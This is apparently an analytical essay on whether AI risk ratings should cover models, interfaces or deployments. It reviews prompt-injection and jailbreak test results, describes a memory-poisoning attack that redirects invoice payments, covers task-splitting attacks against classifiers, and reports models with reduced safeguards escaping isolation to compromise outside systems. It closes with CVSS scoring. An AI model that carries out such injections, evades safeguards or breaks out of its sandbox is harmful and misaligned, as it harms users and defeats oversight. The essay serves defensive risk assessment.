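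Anthropic released Opus 5.5 later in September and reported that it did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test in its card. In the card's summary, Anthropic also warned that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Fable 5.2 followed in November, so an injection rating for this family of models would have needed several revisions within the year.

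### What safeguards change

Anthropic's main defence outside the model against injection is a set of probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Auto mode adds the classifier that checks actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both. Here are the July results for the same models with these protections switched on.

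| Model | Coding, with probes | Desktop, with probes | Browser, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.09%; 15 of 40 | 5.11%; 8 of 14 | 0.08%; 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.41%; 11 of 40 | 0.46%; 3 of 14 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.09%; 5 of 40 | 1.46%; 4 of 14 | 0%; 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

With safeguards on, the browser goes from the weakest interface for most models to the strongest for all of them. For Opus 4.8, auto mode removed more than 99% of successful attempts in the browser, while the probes removed about 70% in coding and under 30% on the desktop. The probes made almost no difference to Mythos 5 in coding. The number of breached scenarios rose from 8 to 11, but the share of successful attempts fell slightly, so chance is a reasonable explanation for the rise.

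The browser column has the stronger safeguard, so these results don't show that browsers are easier to protect. To separate the effect of the safeguard from that of the setting, Anthropic would have to run auto mode in all three settings, or probes alone in the browser. The "without safeguards" figures for the browser also describe a configuration that customers don't get, because Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, an agent product that always uses at least the probes. For coding, the tables don't include results with auto mode, which is Claude Code's default, so they may overstate the risk for someone who keeps that setting.

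The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took its headline from the zero in the last column. The result is impressive, particularly since OpenAI has admitted, as the article notes, that prompt injection may never be fully solved. But with zero breaches in 129 scenarios, the true breach rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, using the standard 95% bound. Anthropic explains in the September card that the browser attacks were aimed at Opus 4.7 and then reused on later models, so attackers who could practise against auto mode itself might succeed.

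Developers also weaken safeguards on purpose when the safeguards interfere with normal use. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced its browser protections with a version that raised false alarms 15 times less often in real traffic. On Opus 4.6 without extended reasoning, attacks succeeded in one of 389 scenarios (0.26%) with the old protections and three (0.77%) with the new ones. The trade looks sensible, but it means that any result reported "with safeguards" needs to specify the version.

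### Gray Swan's competition and benchmark

Gray Swan has come closer to a common test across interfaces with a public competition in which people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios, covering tool use, coding and computer use. An attack succeeded only if it achieved its goal and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. Hiding the attack makes the task harder but is realistic, because a user who sees a strange message may stop the agent or undo the damage. Reading the final reply is therefore a poor way to detect the successful attacks.

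The company then built a benchmark from such competitions, working with several model developers and the British and American government bodies that test AI systems. The benchmark keeps attacks that worked on more than one model and replays them against new models. The September version had 1,804 attacks and 37 scenarios, including data theft, data deletion and unwanted payments. It estimates the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

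For Fable 5.1, the chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Anthropic's breakdown of the runs adds up to only five successful attacks in 7,124, so one or two more successes in coding could change the results considerably. The apparent ranking of interfaces, which the other tests failed to produce, does agree with February's finding that the desktop was the weak point.

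The coding figure is also hard to reconcile with Shade's results for the same model in the same card. The benchmark gives an attacker with 15 attempts a 0.3% chance of success in coding, while Shade breached 31 of 40 scenarios with 200 attempts. The number of attempts explains part of the gap, but Shade also succeeded in 9.26% of individual attempts. Gray Swan had trained Shade on those same scenarios, while the benchmark replays attacks that people devised against other models. The benchmark is therefore closer to an attacker who reuses known tricks, and Shade is closer to one who can practise on a copy of the target.

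The fallback to Opus 4.8 also had different effects in the two tests. On the benchmark, Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1 in about half of the coding runs, and attacks succeeded about as rarely in those runs as in the ones Fable 5.1 answered. The benchmark's fixed attacks hardly ever work on either model, so this result gives little evidence about which model is weaker.

The benchmark does allow comparisons between developers. In July, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of hijacking Opus 5, 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of that OpenAI model. The other GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, were more vulnerable, at 30.4% and 43.9%. By September, the lowest rate outside Anthropic was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most others fell between 24% and 53%. These differences are much larger than the difference between interfaces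 for Fable 5.1, so on this evidence a firm choosing an agent would learn more from knowing its model than its interface.

The results call for caution because Anthropic chose which ones to publish. Gray Swan also tested the Claude models without injection-specific protections, which should have put them at a disadvantage, but tested the others through their public services, with whatever protections those included. Models that people attacked during the competitions tend to score worse because some of the attacks were made for them, so Anthropic left those models out in September. The larger set of scenarios and attacks, together with the new fallback, also raised Opus 5's score from 2.0% to 4.8%, so comparing one model's July score with another's September score would be misleading.

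Other developers' disclosures are less useful for comparing interfaces, although OpenAI's GPT-5.6 tests did separate injections typed into chat from those arriving through tools. VentureBeat compared developers' security disclosures in March 2026 and found large gaps. It cited an outside test by the company Promptfoo, in which the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when the attacker could continue over several turns. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. Jailbreaks come from users, so this isn't an injection rate, but an outsider injecting instructions benefits similarly from repeated attempts.

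### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and no attempt affects the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For Opus 5 in the July coding test, *p* was 0.56% and *n* was 200, which gives a predicted breach rate of about 67%, or about 27 of the 40 scenarios. Shade breached 13, or 32.5%. The calculation also overestimates the breach rate in other tests. The last two rows use an older Gray Swan benchmark result for Opus 4.5, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

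| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted share breached | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, desktop | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula fails because scenarios differ in difficulty. On the desktop, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts is about 15 successes, all in one scenario. Attacks succeeded about once in 13 attempts in that scenario and never in the other 13, so the average rate describes neither group. Whenever successes cluster like this, the formula overestimates the number of breached scenarios, and the error can grow with the number of attempts, as the two Opus 4.5 rows show. An attacker who finds wording that works and keeps using it adds to the clustering.

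The lower measured share shouldn't reassure the owner of any one deployment, because the owner can't tell from either percentage whether the deployment resembles the scenario that failed or the 13 that held. The owner could find out only by attacking the deployment itself, or at least a scenario with the same tools and data.

Which unit matters more depends on the attacker. If an attacker can keep trying against one company, the share of scenarios breached is the better measure because it shows how often an agent eventually breaks. If an attacker sends the same poisoned email to 1,000 inboxes and needs to hijack only a few agents, the success rate per attempt is more useful. At 0.56% per attempt, the attacker can expect five or six successes on average, even if they are clustered, provided the inboxes resemble the test scenarios. A rating that gave only one of the two numbers would badly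 understate the danger from one of these attackers, even though both could use the same injection against the same model and interface.

All of these figures also cover only attacks that reach the agent. They don't measure how often that happens or how much damage follows. A coding agent with production credentials could be riskier than a browser agent that can only read the news, even if attackers hijack it less often.

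A rating that uses an attack success rate must therefore state the unit, the number of attempts, the safeguards in force and, as with refusal scores, the version of the test. "Opus 5, coding, 0.56%" is nearly useless because it omits all four. "Shade breached 13 of 40 coding scenarios within 200 attempts each, without probes or fallback, in the July 2026 test" is clumsy, but a security team could compare it with another result and see which differences in the test might explain the gap.

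## Whether to rate the model or the deployment

In those tests, hijacking rates changed with the model, the safeguards and the version of the test at least as much as with the interface. This casts some doubt on the premise that interfaces are distinct and stable enough to rate. A rater could instead give each model one rating for all its uses, or rate each deployment with the permissions, data and safeguards it has.

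### The case for one rating per model

A model that can find unknown flaws in a web browser has that ability in every product built on it, though the product affects who can use the ability and how easily. Anyone deciding whether to release a model or how closely to guard its weights (the learned numbers that make it up) therefore has good reason to rate the model itself first.

The plain API strengthens this argument, because a competent programmer can turn it into an agent with a short harness that the model's developer never sees. If the developer gave the API a low rating because it changes nothing directly, the rating would leave out the harness. An API may carry the risk of any harness a customer can attach, which would put it close to autonomous code execution. When Anthropic tested Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, it included custom harnesses and multi-agent pipelines among the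 jailbreak methods the safeguards had to withstand.

An API customer's requests all pass through the developer's safeguards, but someone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. The Decoder points out that monitoring, classifiers and user limits all depend on controlling access to the model. DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights are public, sometimes refused reverse-engineering tasks, but trying again got past the refusal. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that this model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that open models might not repeat the larger jumps closed models made in spring 2026. If they do repeat them, rating a closed model's chat deployment will be little help in judging who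 can use the same capability half a year later.

Developers also add tools to products after release. A chat product's rating goes out of date when the developer adds a code interpreter, but a rating of the model still applies if testers had already given the model such tools.

A model can do harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A scheme that rated only released products would have missed these models. But the incident doesn't clearly favour rating the model alone, because a test environment with code execution, reduced safeguards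 and flawed isolation is also a dangerous deployment.

The argument for model ratings also depends on testers being able to measure capability separately from the harness, which they can do only roughly. AISI reports that raising the limit on computing power in agent tests changes the capability it measures. When Anthropic gave its models a file-based memory for the card game Slay the Spire, Fable 5's performance improved three times as much as Opus 4.8's. A model rating is therefore a rating of the model in the best harness its testers tried.

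### Where the frontier frameworks draw the line

In a frontier safety framework, a developer commits to applying particular protections once a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI and Anthropic define most of these levels by what the model can do.

| Developer | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | Build working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
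| Anthropic | CB-1, chemical and biological | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic | CB-2, chemical and biological | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of novel weapons |
| Anthropic | Tier 2, cybersecurity | "Conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously", developing new attack methods along the way |

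None of these definitions mentions a chat window or an API, but some describe abilities that depend on the interface. For example, a model can't attack a network on its own unless someone has given it tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced in September 2026 that Astra had met the Critical cyber threshold, describes the threshold in terms of what the model can do "with the right tools and access". In effect, the cyber thresholds already apply to the model with its most dangerous interface, which is sensible before a release.

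OpenAI considers deployment at the next step. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company judges how likely severe harm is "in the context of deployment", taking safeguards into account, and holds back a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, regardless of release plans. These rules may change, since OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company's more recent *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

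Anthropic also has a threshold that depends on how a model is used. Its threat model for misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have "extensive access to sensitive assets", and that have some capacity to act autonomously and covertly. A model has access only to what someone gives it, so testing the model alone can't determine whether it meets this threshold.

### The case for rating deployments

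A coding agent with production credentials can do far more damage than the same agent in a test environment, but the model rating is the same for both. The model's developer can't correct the rating because it usually doesn't know which credentials its customers have given the agent.

OpenAI proposes that governments require developers, model-hosting services, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Rating each deployment fits this division of responsibility, because whoever rates a deployment can also make it safer.

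Rating every deployment would take a lot of work. One popular model may have many thousands of deployments, and a small firm is unlikely to have anyone who can assess its own, or much reason to rate itself strictly. Ratings by interface could serve as defaults. The firm would start with the usual entries for a tool-using agent and change those that don't match its installation. CVSS similarly divides the work between a base score and environmental metrics. The default would have to list its assumptions so that the firm could see which ones to correct.

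### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released one set of weights in June 2026 as two products. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and some other subjects. Claude Mythos 5 had the cyber safeguards lifted and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones.

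Anthropic chose which configuration to test according to the question it was asking.

| Question | What Anthropic tested | Its judgement |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the model at cyberattacks? | Mythos 5 through the API, safeguards off | Tier 1, the lower of two tiers, though the strongest model it had tested |
| Does Fable 5 help attackers more than Opus 4.8 does? | Whether the classifiers fired during those tests | No |
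| How hard are the cyber safeguards to break? | Fable 5, or Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Extremely hard, though not impossible |
| How capable is it with chemical and biological weapons? | Mostly an earlier version without harmlessness training; final Mythos 5 for some tests | Treated as CB-1; below CB-2, but less clearly than earlier models |
| Might it act against its operators or users? | Mainly Mythos 5, with Fable 5 treated as a mixture of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 | Very low risk |

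The cyber results show how much the performance of one set of weights can differ between configurations. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of 250 trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic expects Fable 5 to perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 because most interfaces send flagged Fable 5 requests to that model, which would make Fable 5 about a tenth as successful as Mythos 5 on this test.

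Anthropic inferred this from the classifiers and published no cyber scores for Fable 5 in the card. In another test, on exploiting flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. The stronger model had presumably done some work by then, though it may only have been reading code, since Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 made no progress on its cyber tests when the classifiers blocked responses outright.

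Nobody was trying to evade the safeguards in those runs. When AISI's testers did try, they developed a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get several malicious tool calls in a row, but they couldn't reliably complete a long attack. Anthropic had weighted the classifiers' training data towards long agent tasks, and a long attack gives a classifier more chances to detect it. The findings were interim, and AISI was still adapting its methods to agents. But the safeguards seem to have protected better against an agent carrying out an attack than against a person asking for advice, and a single rating for "Fable 5 with safeguards" would hide that difference.

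Anthropic made a single judgement of the catastrophic risk from biological weapons for both products. It rated the risk as low, but higher than for any previous model. It thought a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights, in which case Fable 5's classifiers would be irrelevant.

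General release also led Anthropic to assess more ways a misaligned model might cause a catastrophe. For Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use, it had not assessed whether the model might undermine research at other AI developers or decisions inside major governments. It assessed both for Fable 5. It counted governments' cautious use of AI as a moderate protection and its own limited ability to monitor outside deployments as a weak one. Anthropic still rated the overall risk "very low", but based that rating partly on who would use the model and what they would let it do.

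### Astra in a simulated network and in a chat window

In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described attacks on a simulated company network with fairly strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results don't reflect performance in public deployments where those safeguards are active.

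A model in a chat window can't connect to a network, so the 12 successes are not an estimate of what a chat-only deployment would do. They do show what the model may know how to do. A patient user could run the commands the model suggests and paste back the output, acting as a slow harness. How often Astra would still succeed this way depends on the user's skill, the number of steps and whether the safeguards stop the conversation, none of which AISI's test measured.

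A direct test would give people of varying skill a chat window and the same network, then compare them with people who had only a search engine. Anthropic ran a similar test for chemical weapons, comparing seven PhD chemists who used Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet. It found significant uplift, but the trial was very small.

The Astra result also matters more to some raters than to others. OpenAI should weigh it heavily when deciding who gets access to the model. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but let only a limited group use its full cyber capabilities. OpenAI's published perfect score for Astra on an exploit-writing benchmark also came from a non-default form of access, called Daybreak Blue.

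A hospital that offers its staff a chat window can learn little from the result about outside attackers, who would have no reason to go through the hospital to reach the model. The result is more relevant to a company that runs Astra as an agent inside its own network. The agent starts with legitimate access, so the head start in AISI's test is less artificial, and the company depends on both the safeguards and the model's good behavior.

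### Models and systems in EU law

The EU AI Act has separate duties for models and for the systems built on them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes the duties for models. Under Article 55, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. The Act does not specify which technical tests count as good evidence.

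Under the Act, a model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. The duties that apply to the system depend mainly on its purpose. Software for screening job applicants normally counts as high-risk, so its provider must manage risks throughout the software's life and design it for human oversight. The employer using it has duties too, such as assigning competent people to supervise it.

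Neither set of duties depends on the interface. The recruiter's CV-scoring program would normally be high-risk even though it only makes plain API calls, while an agent running unrestricted code on a hobbyist's laptop might not be. This makes sense for a law meant to protect the people a decision affects, because unfairly rejecting an applicant does the same harm through any interface. But an EU category doesn't measure how easily someone could hijack the system, so a security team would still need a technical rating.

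### Three hard cases

When a chat product gains a code interpreter, the added risk depends on what the interpreter can access. A model rating misses this risk because the weights haven't changed, and the label "code execution" doesn't show how much access the interpreter has. If the interpreter runs in a sealed sandbox and sees only uploaded files, a poisoned spreadsheet might make the model return altered figures. With network access, the same spreadsheet might make the model send the uploaded files to an attacker. With a company password as well, the model could damage whatever systems the password opens.

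The rater should therefore check again what outside content the model reads, what it can change and who approves its actions, but someone has to start that check. Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Adding a code interpreter to an existing product would not obviously meet that condition, although the company's regular risk reports might cover it.

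An API that a customer's program calls in a loop is harder to rate because nobody sees the whole system. A stateless API keeps no conversation between calls, so the program sends the history again each time. The customer may be running a fully autonomous agent while the developer sees what look like unrelated text requests. The customer should rate this deployment as autonomous code execution, and the developer should rate the API on the assumption that some customers will build such agents.

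Developers can partly test whether their safeguards stop attacks split across requests. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could run a model for up to 400 turns, divide a cyber task into harmless-looking pieces and rewind whenever the classifiers blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks with Opus 4.8's default safeguards and 5% with Fable 5's, although many of the tasks were simple. Anthropic also keeps all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread across many requests. But if an attacker divided the work between several companies' models, each company would see only a fragment, so a developer can't assume in its rating that it will see the pattern.

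In the last case, a user pastes a supplier's document into a chat window. A hidden instruction in the document causes the model to save a note to its memory that invoices from this supplier should be paid into a new bank account. A month later, an agent on the same account, with access to the payment system, reads the note as if it were the user's own preference.

Separate ratings could miss this attack. Someone rating the chat window would see that it can't make payments, and someone rating the agent might check its email and web access but trust the memory. The hazard comes from the connection between the two interfaces. Whoever rates the agent should therefore treat its memory as outside content whenever another interface that reads outside content can write to it. OpenAI avoided a related problem by launching ChatGPT agent with memory turned off. A company that wants to keep memory could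 record where each note came from and require approval before the agent acts on notes that didn't come directly from the user.

### Combining the ratings

A company may still want one risk figure for a model that its staff use through several interfaces. It could use the figure for the riskiest interface, add the risks together, or average them weighted by exposure (how much people use each interface). Here is an invented example for one company.

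| Interface | Sessions a year | Incidents per 100,000 sessions | Average loss per incident | Expected loss a year | Expected loss per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000,000 | 2 | $500 | $10,000 | $0.01 |
| Plain API | 500,000 | 2 | $1,000 | $10,000 | $0.02 |
| Tool use | 100,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $50,000 | $0.50 |
| Code execution | 10,000 | 20 | $100,000 | $200,000 | $20.00 |

The worst interface has an expected loss of $20 per session, the total is $270,000 a year, and the exposure-weighted average is about 17 cents per session. If chat use doubles and nothing else changes, the total rises to $280,000, but the average falls to about 11 cents because the added sessions each have a low expected loss. The average is therefore a poor headline figure, since a manager who tracked it would see an improvement of more than a third in a year when the company expected to lose more money.

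The worst-interface rating also has a weakness, which is that it ignores how much each interface is used. If tool use grew tenfold, the total would rise to $720,000, but the worst-interface rating would stay at $20 per session. Its advantage is that the rater only has to rank the interfaces, so it works with bands such as Low and High, which can't legitimately be added. It also suits decisions about what to allow, because a thousand safe chat sessions don't make one dangerous agent acceptable. The rater should include only interfaces that the deployment can reach, directly or through shared memory. Otherwise, a school that bought only a chat window would receive the rating of a coding agent.

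The total expected loss across deployments is best for budgets and insurance, provided the company has real estimates of frequency and loss. Few companies will have them, because published attack success rates measure neither. Adding the losses can also count an incident twice if it starts in chat and ends in an agent, and an expected loss of $200,000 could hide a small chance of a loss that would close the company.

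Emmerson and colleagues' Systemic Risk Index scores models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. Each item appears in four altered versions and in a simulated deployment with documents, a conversation history and pressure to finish a task. Readers can compare models by their average across these conditions or by the average of their lowest score on each item. Switching to the lowest scores lowered the 18 models' results by 14 to 37 points out of 100 and could change their order. Some drop is inevitable, because a minimum can't exceed an average and random variation lowers it further. But the wide range suggests that averages are a much poorer guide to worst-case performance for some models than for others.

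The index also has a slider for combining a model's behavior with its capability. With *s* as the safety score, *c* as the capability score and *w* as the weight on capability, the formula is:

score = *s*^(1 − *w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 gets a combined score of 80 if capability counts for nothing, 40 if only capability counts and about 57 if the two count equally. The data can't show which weight is right. A developer worried about theft of the model would give capability more weight than a company with a locked-down chat window would.

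In a survey of 21 people who tried the dashboard, 20 agreed that they understood what the score represented, but only 10 agreed that they understood what it did not. The sample was small, and the researchers didn't test whether people's understanding was correct. Still, the result is a reason to print each interface's rating next to any combined figure, along with the rule that produced the combined figure.

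## How CVSS turns properties of a flaw into a score

Long before AI agents existed, security teams had to choose between rating a software flaw once and rating it separately for each installation. The same web server flaw may exist on thousands of machines, some open to the internet and others on a factory's private network. CVSS gives the flaw a base score and uses environmental metrics to adjust that score for a particular installation. AIVSS builds on CVSS scores, so any weakness in how CVSS produces them carries over to the ratings of AI agents.

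### Five versions in 18 years

In 2003, the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a US advisory body, commissioned a group of security experts to design an open, simple way to describe how severe a flaw is. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, took over the system in 2005 and released version 1 the same year (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022, *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*).

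Version 1 had not gone through broad peer review, and problems appeared once organisations used it. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) reports that scores bunched around a few values and that some serious flaws scored as low as 2.3. Organisations also scored the same flaw differently. Much of the disagreement was over flaws like cross-site scripting, where a weakness in a website lets an attacker run code in visitors' browsers. Some analysts scored the harm to the website and others the harm to the visitors. In version 2, released in 2007, FIRST told everyone to score only the harm to the website, which was simple to follow but left out the harm to visitors, who were the main victims.

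In version 3.0, released in 2015, FIRST brought wider effects back into the score with a metric called Scope, which recorded whether an attack could affect anything beyond the flawed component's own security boundary. FIRST also added a metric for whether someone other than the attacker has to take part, for example by opening a file. Version 2 had counted that as part of the attack's complexity.

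CVSS version 3.1, released in 2019, kept the metrics and the base formula and mainly clarified the instructions. According to INCIBE's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, one aim was to stress that a base score measures severity, not risk.

Version 4.0, which FIRST released on November 1, 2023, dropped the formula, which critics had attacked for years. It also dropped Scope, because vendors were unsure how to use it and scored flaws inconsistently, according to Qualys' *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023). In response to complaints that many base scores were too high, it let information about real attacks lower a score by more than before.

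### Who fills in which metrics

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) divides the metrics that affect the score into three groups.

| Group | What it records | Who fills it in | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | How an attacker reaches and exploits the flaw, and what the attack damages | Usually the vendor or an analyst who writes security bulletins | There is no score |
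| Threat (called "temporal" before 4.0) | Whether attacks or working attack code exist | The organisation running the software | The score assumes attackers are using the flaw |
| Environmental | How important the affected system is, and how it differs from the usual installation | The organisation running the software | The base values stand, and the system counts as highly important |

A fourth, supplemental group carries extra information, such as whether attackers can automate the attack, but never changes the score.

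CVSS divides scoring between the vendor and the customer according to what each knows. A vendor knows how its product works but not which customers put it behind a firewall. Customers can override any base metric. For example, a company that runs a service with reduced rights instead of the usual administrator rights can lower the impact values from High to Low. An override can also raise the score, for instance when a company gives everyone administrator rights that the vendor expected few people to have.

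Since the base score has to apply to every customer, the rater assumes a reasonable worst case, in which the attacker knows the system well and the system is in whatever configuration the attack needs. For a coding agent, a flaw exploitable only when the agent runs commands without approval would get a base score that assumes no approval. A firm that requires approval would have to lower the score for its own deployment.

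FIRST asks people to label each score with the metric groups used to calculate it. CVSS-B uses only the base metrics, and CVSS-BTE adds the threat and environmental metrics. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes a full CVSS-BTE score as "much closer to 'Risk'". Many organisations use only the base score.

The guide's advice on software libraries comes closest to the problem of rating one model behind several interfaces. Many products can share a library, and someone scoring a flaw in it can't know how each one uses it, so FIRST has them assume the reasonable worst case and, where possible, write down the assumptions. Each product then needs its own score. For example, a flaw in an image-conversion library gets the value for network attacks, because programs that use the library are likely to accept pictures from the internet. For a program that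 opens only local files, the flaw gets the lower, local value, and for one that never calls the faulty code, it scores 0.

FIRST also allows several base scores for one flaw when the flaw behaves differently across product versions or operating systems, as long as each score is labelled with what it covers. A vendor that publishes only one score must publish the highest. An AI developer could follow the same rules, treating the plain API like a library and scoring each of its own products separately.

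A model's susceptibility to prompt injection is only partly comparable to a flaw in a software library. A library flaw is usually a specific error that a programmer can find and fix, while susceptibility to prompt injection is a tendency of the whole model that varies with the attacker and the safeguards.

### The version 3.1 formula

Version 3.1 has eight base metrics. The rater gives seven of them verbal values, each of which stands for a number in the formula. The eighth, Scope, determines which of two formulas applies.

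| Metric | Values |
|---|---|
| Attack vector (*AV*): where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (*AC*) | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (*PR*) | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
| User interaction (*UI*) | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Loss of confidentiality (*C*), integrity (*I*) and availability (*A*) | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

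Confidentiality is about who can read the data, integrity about whether it is still correct, and availability about whether the system still works. When the attack stays within the component's security boundary, so that scope is "unchanged", FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives these equations:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]

Exploitability = 8.22 × *AV* × *AC* × *PR* × *UI*

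Base score = Impact + Exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place

If the impact is zero, the score is zero.

One example is a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account, special preparation or another person's help, and that gives the attacker complete control. The losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all high, so the impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. The exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The two add up to 9.76, which CVSS rounds up to 9.8, a Critical score.

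If the attacker needs local access to the machine and nothing else changes, the attack vector value falls from 0.85 to 0.55 and the exploitability to 2.52. The sum is 8.39, so the flaw scores 8.4 and moves down to High. It would score 8.8 if the attacker had to be on an adjacent network, such as the same office Wi-Fi, and 6.8 if the attacker had to touch the machine.

The CVSS attack vector therefore already captures one aspect of an interface, which is how an attacker reaches the flaw. Since version 1, raters have given the same damage different scores depending on this access. For AI models, however, the interface also determines what the model can do once someone reaches it, and CVSS covers that in its impact metrics.

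Prompt injection shows how the route to a model and the resulting damage combine in a score. Suppose a poisoned document can only distort a chatbot's answer, and the user has to supply the document. Under FIRST's guidance, raters would treat this as a local attack even if the file arrived by email. With low loss of integrity and no other damage, the version 3.1 score is 3.3, or Low. If an agent instead fetches the same text from the web unprompted and the attacker gains complete control of its system, the score is 9.8. The attack vector and the user's part in the attack account for 2 of the 6.5 points between the scores, and what the attacker can do afterwards accounts for the other 4.5.

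### Objections to the arithmetic

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), some of whom had helped to develop CVSS, criticised it in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018) and *Time to Change the CVSS?* (2021). Part of the 2018 critique concerned misuse. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that the researchers thought too many organisations used base scores to judge their own risk. Bruce (2019), a member of Intel's product security team, replied in *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a mailing-list discussion of the 2018 paper, that this was a failure of vulnerability management and not of CVSS.

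The SEI researchers' other objection applies even when everyone uses the scores as FIRST intends. As Mell and colleagues summarise it from the 2021 article, metric values such as "network" and "local" are only ordinal, yet the formula turns them into numbers and multiplies them. FIRST's specification doesn't justify the numbers or the formula, and the SEI researchers compared the result to claiming that "faster + fastest = 6".

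The numbers assigned to the attack vectors can affect a flaw's severity rating even if the vectors' order stays the same. If FIRST had set the adjacent network at 0.75 and local access at 0.70, the order would not change, but the local flaw that scored 8.4 would score 9.1 and count as Critical instead of High. A company that patches Critical flaws within days and High ones within a month would then patch the same flaw sooner.

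CVSS also gives the same weight to unrelated obstacles. The need for access to an adjacent network, for an ordinary user account and for another person's involvement each have the value 0.62, compared with 0.85 when there is no such need. If an attack with no other barriers faces any one of the three, its score falls from 9.8 to 8.8. The shared value doesn't show that these obstacles are equally hard to overcome, though they may be.

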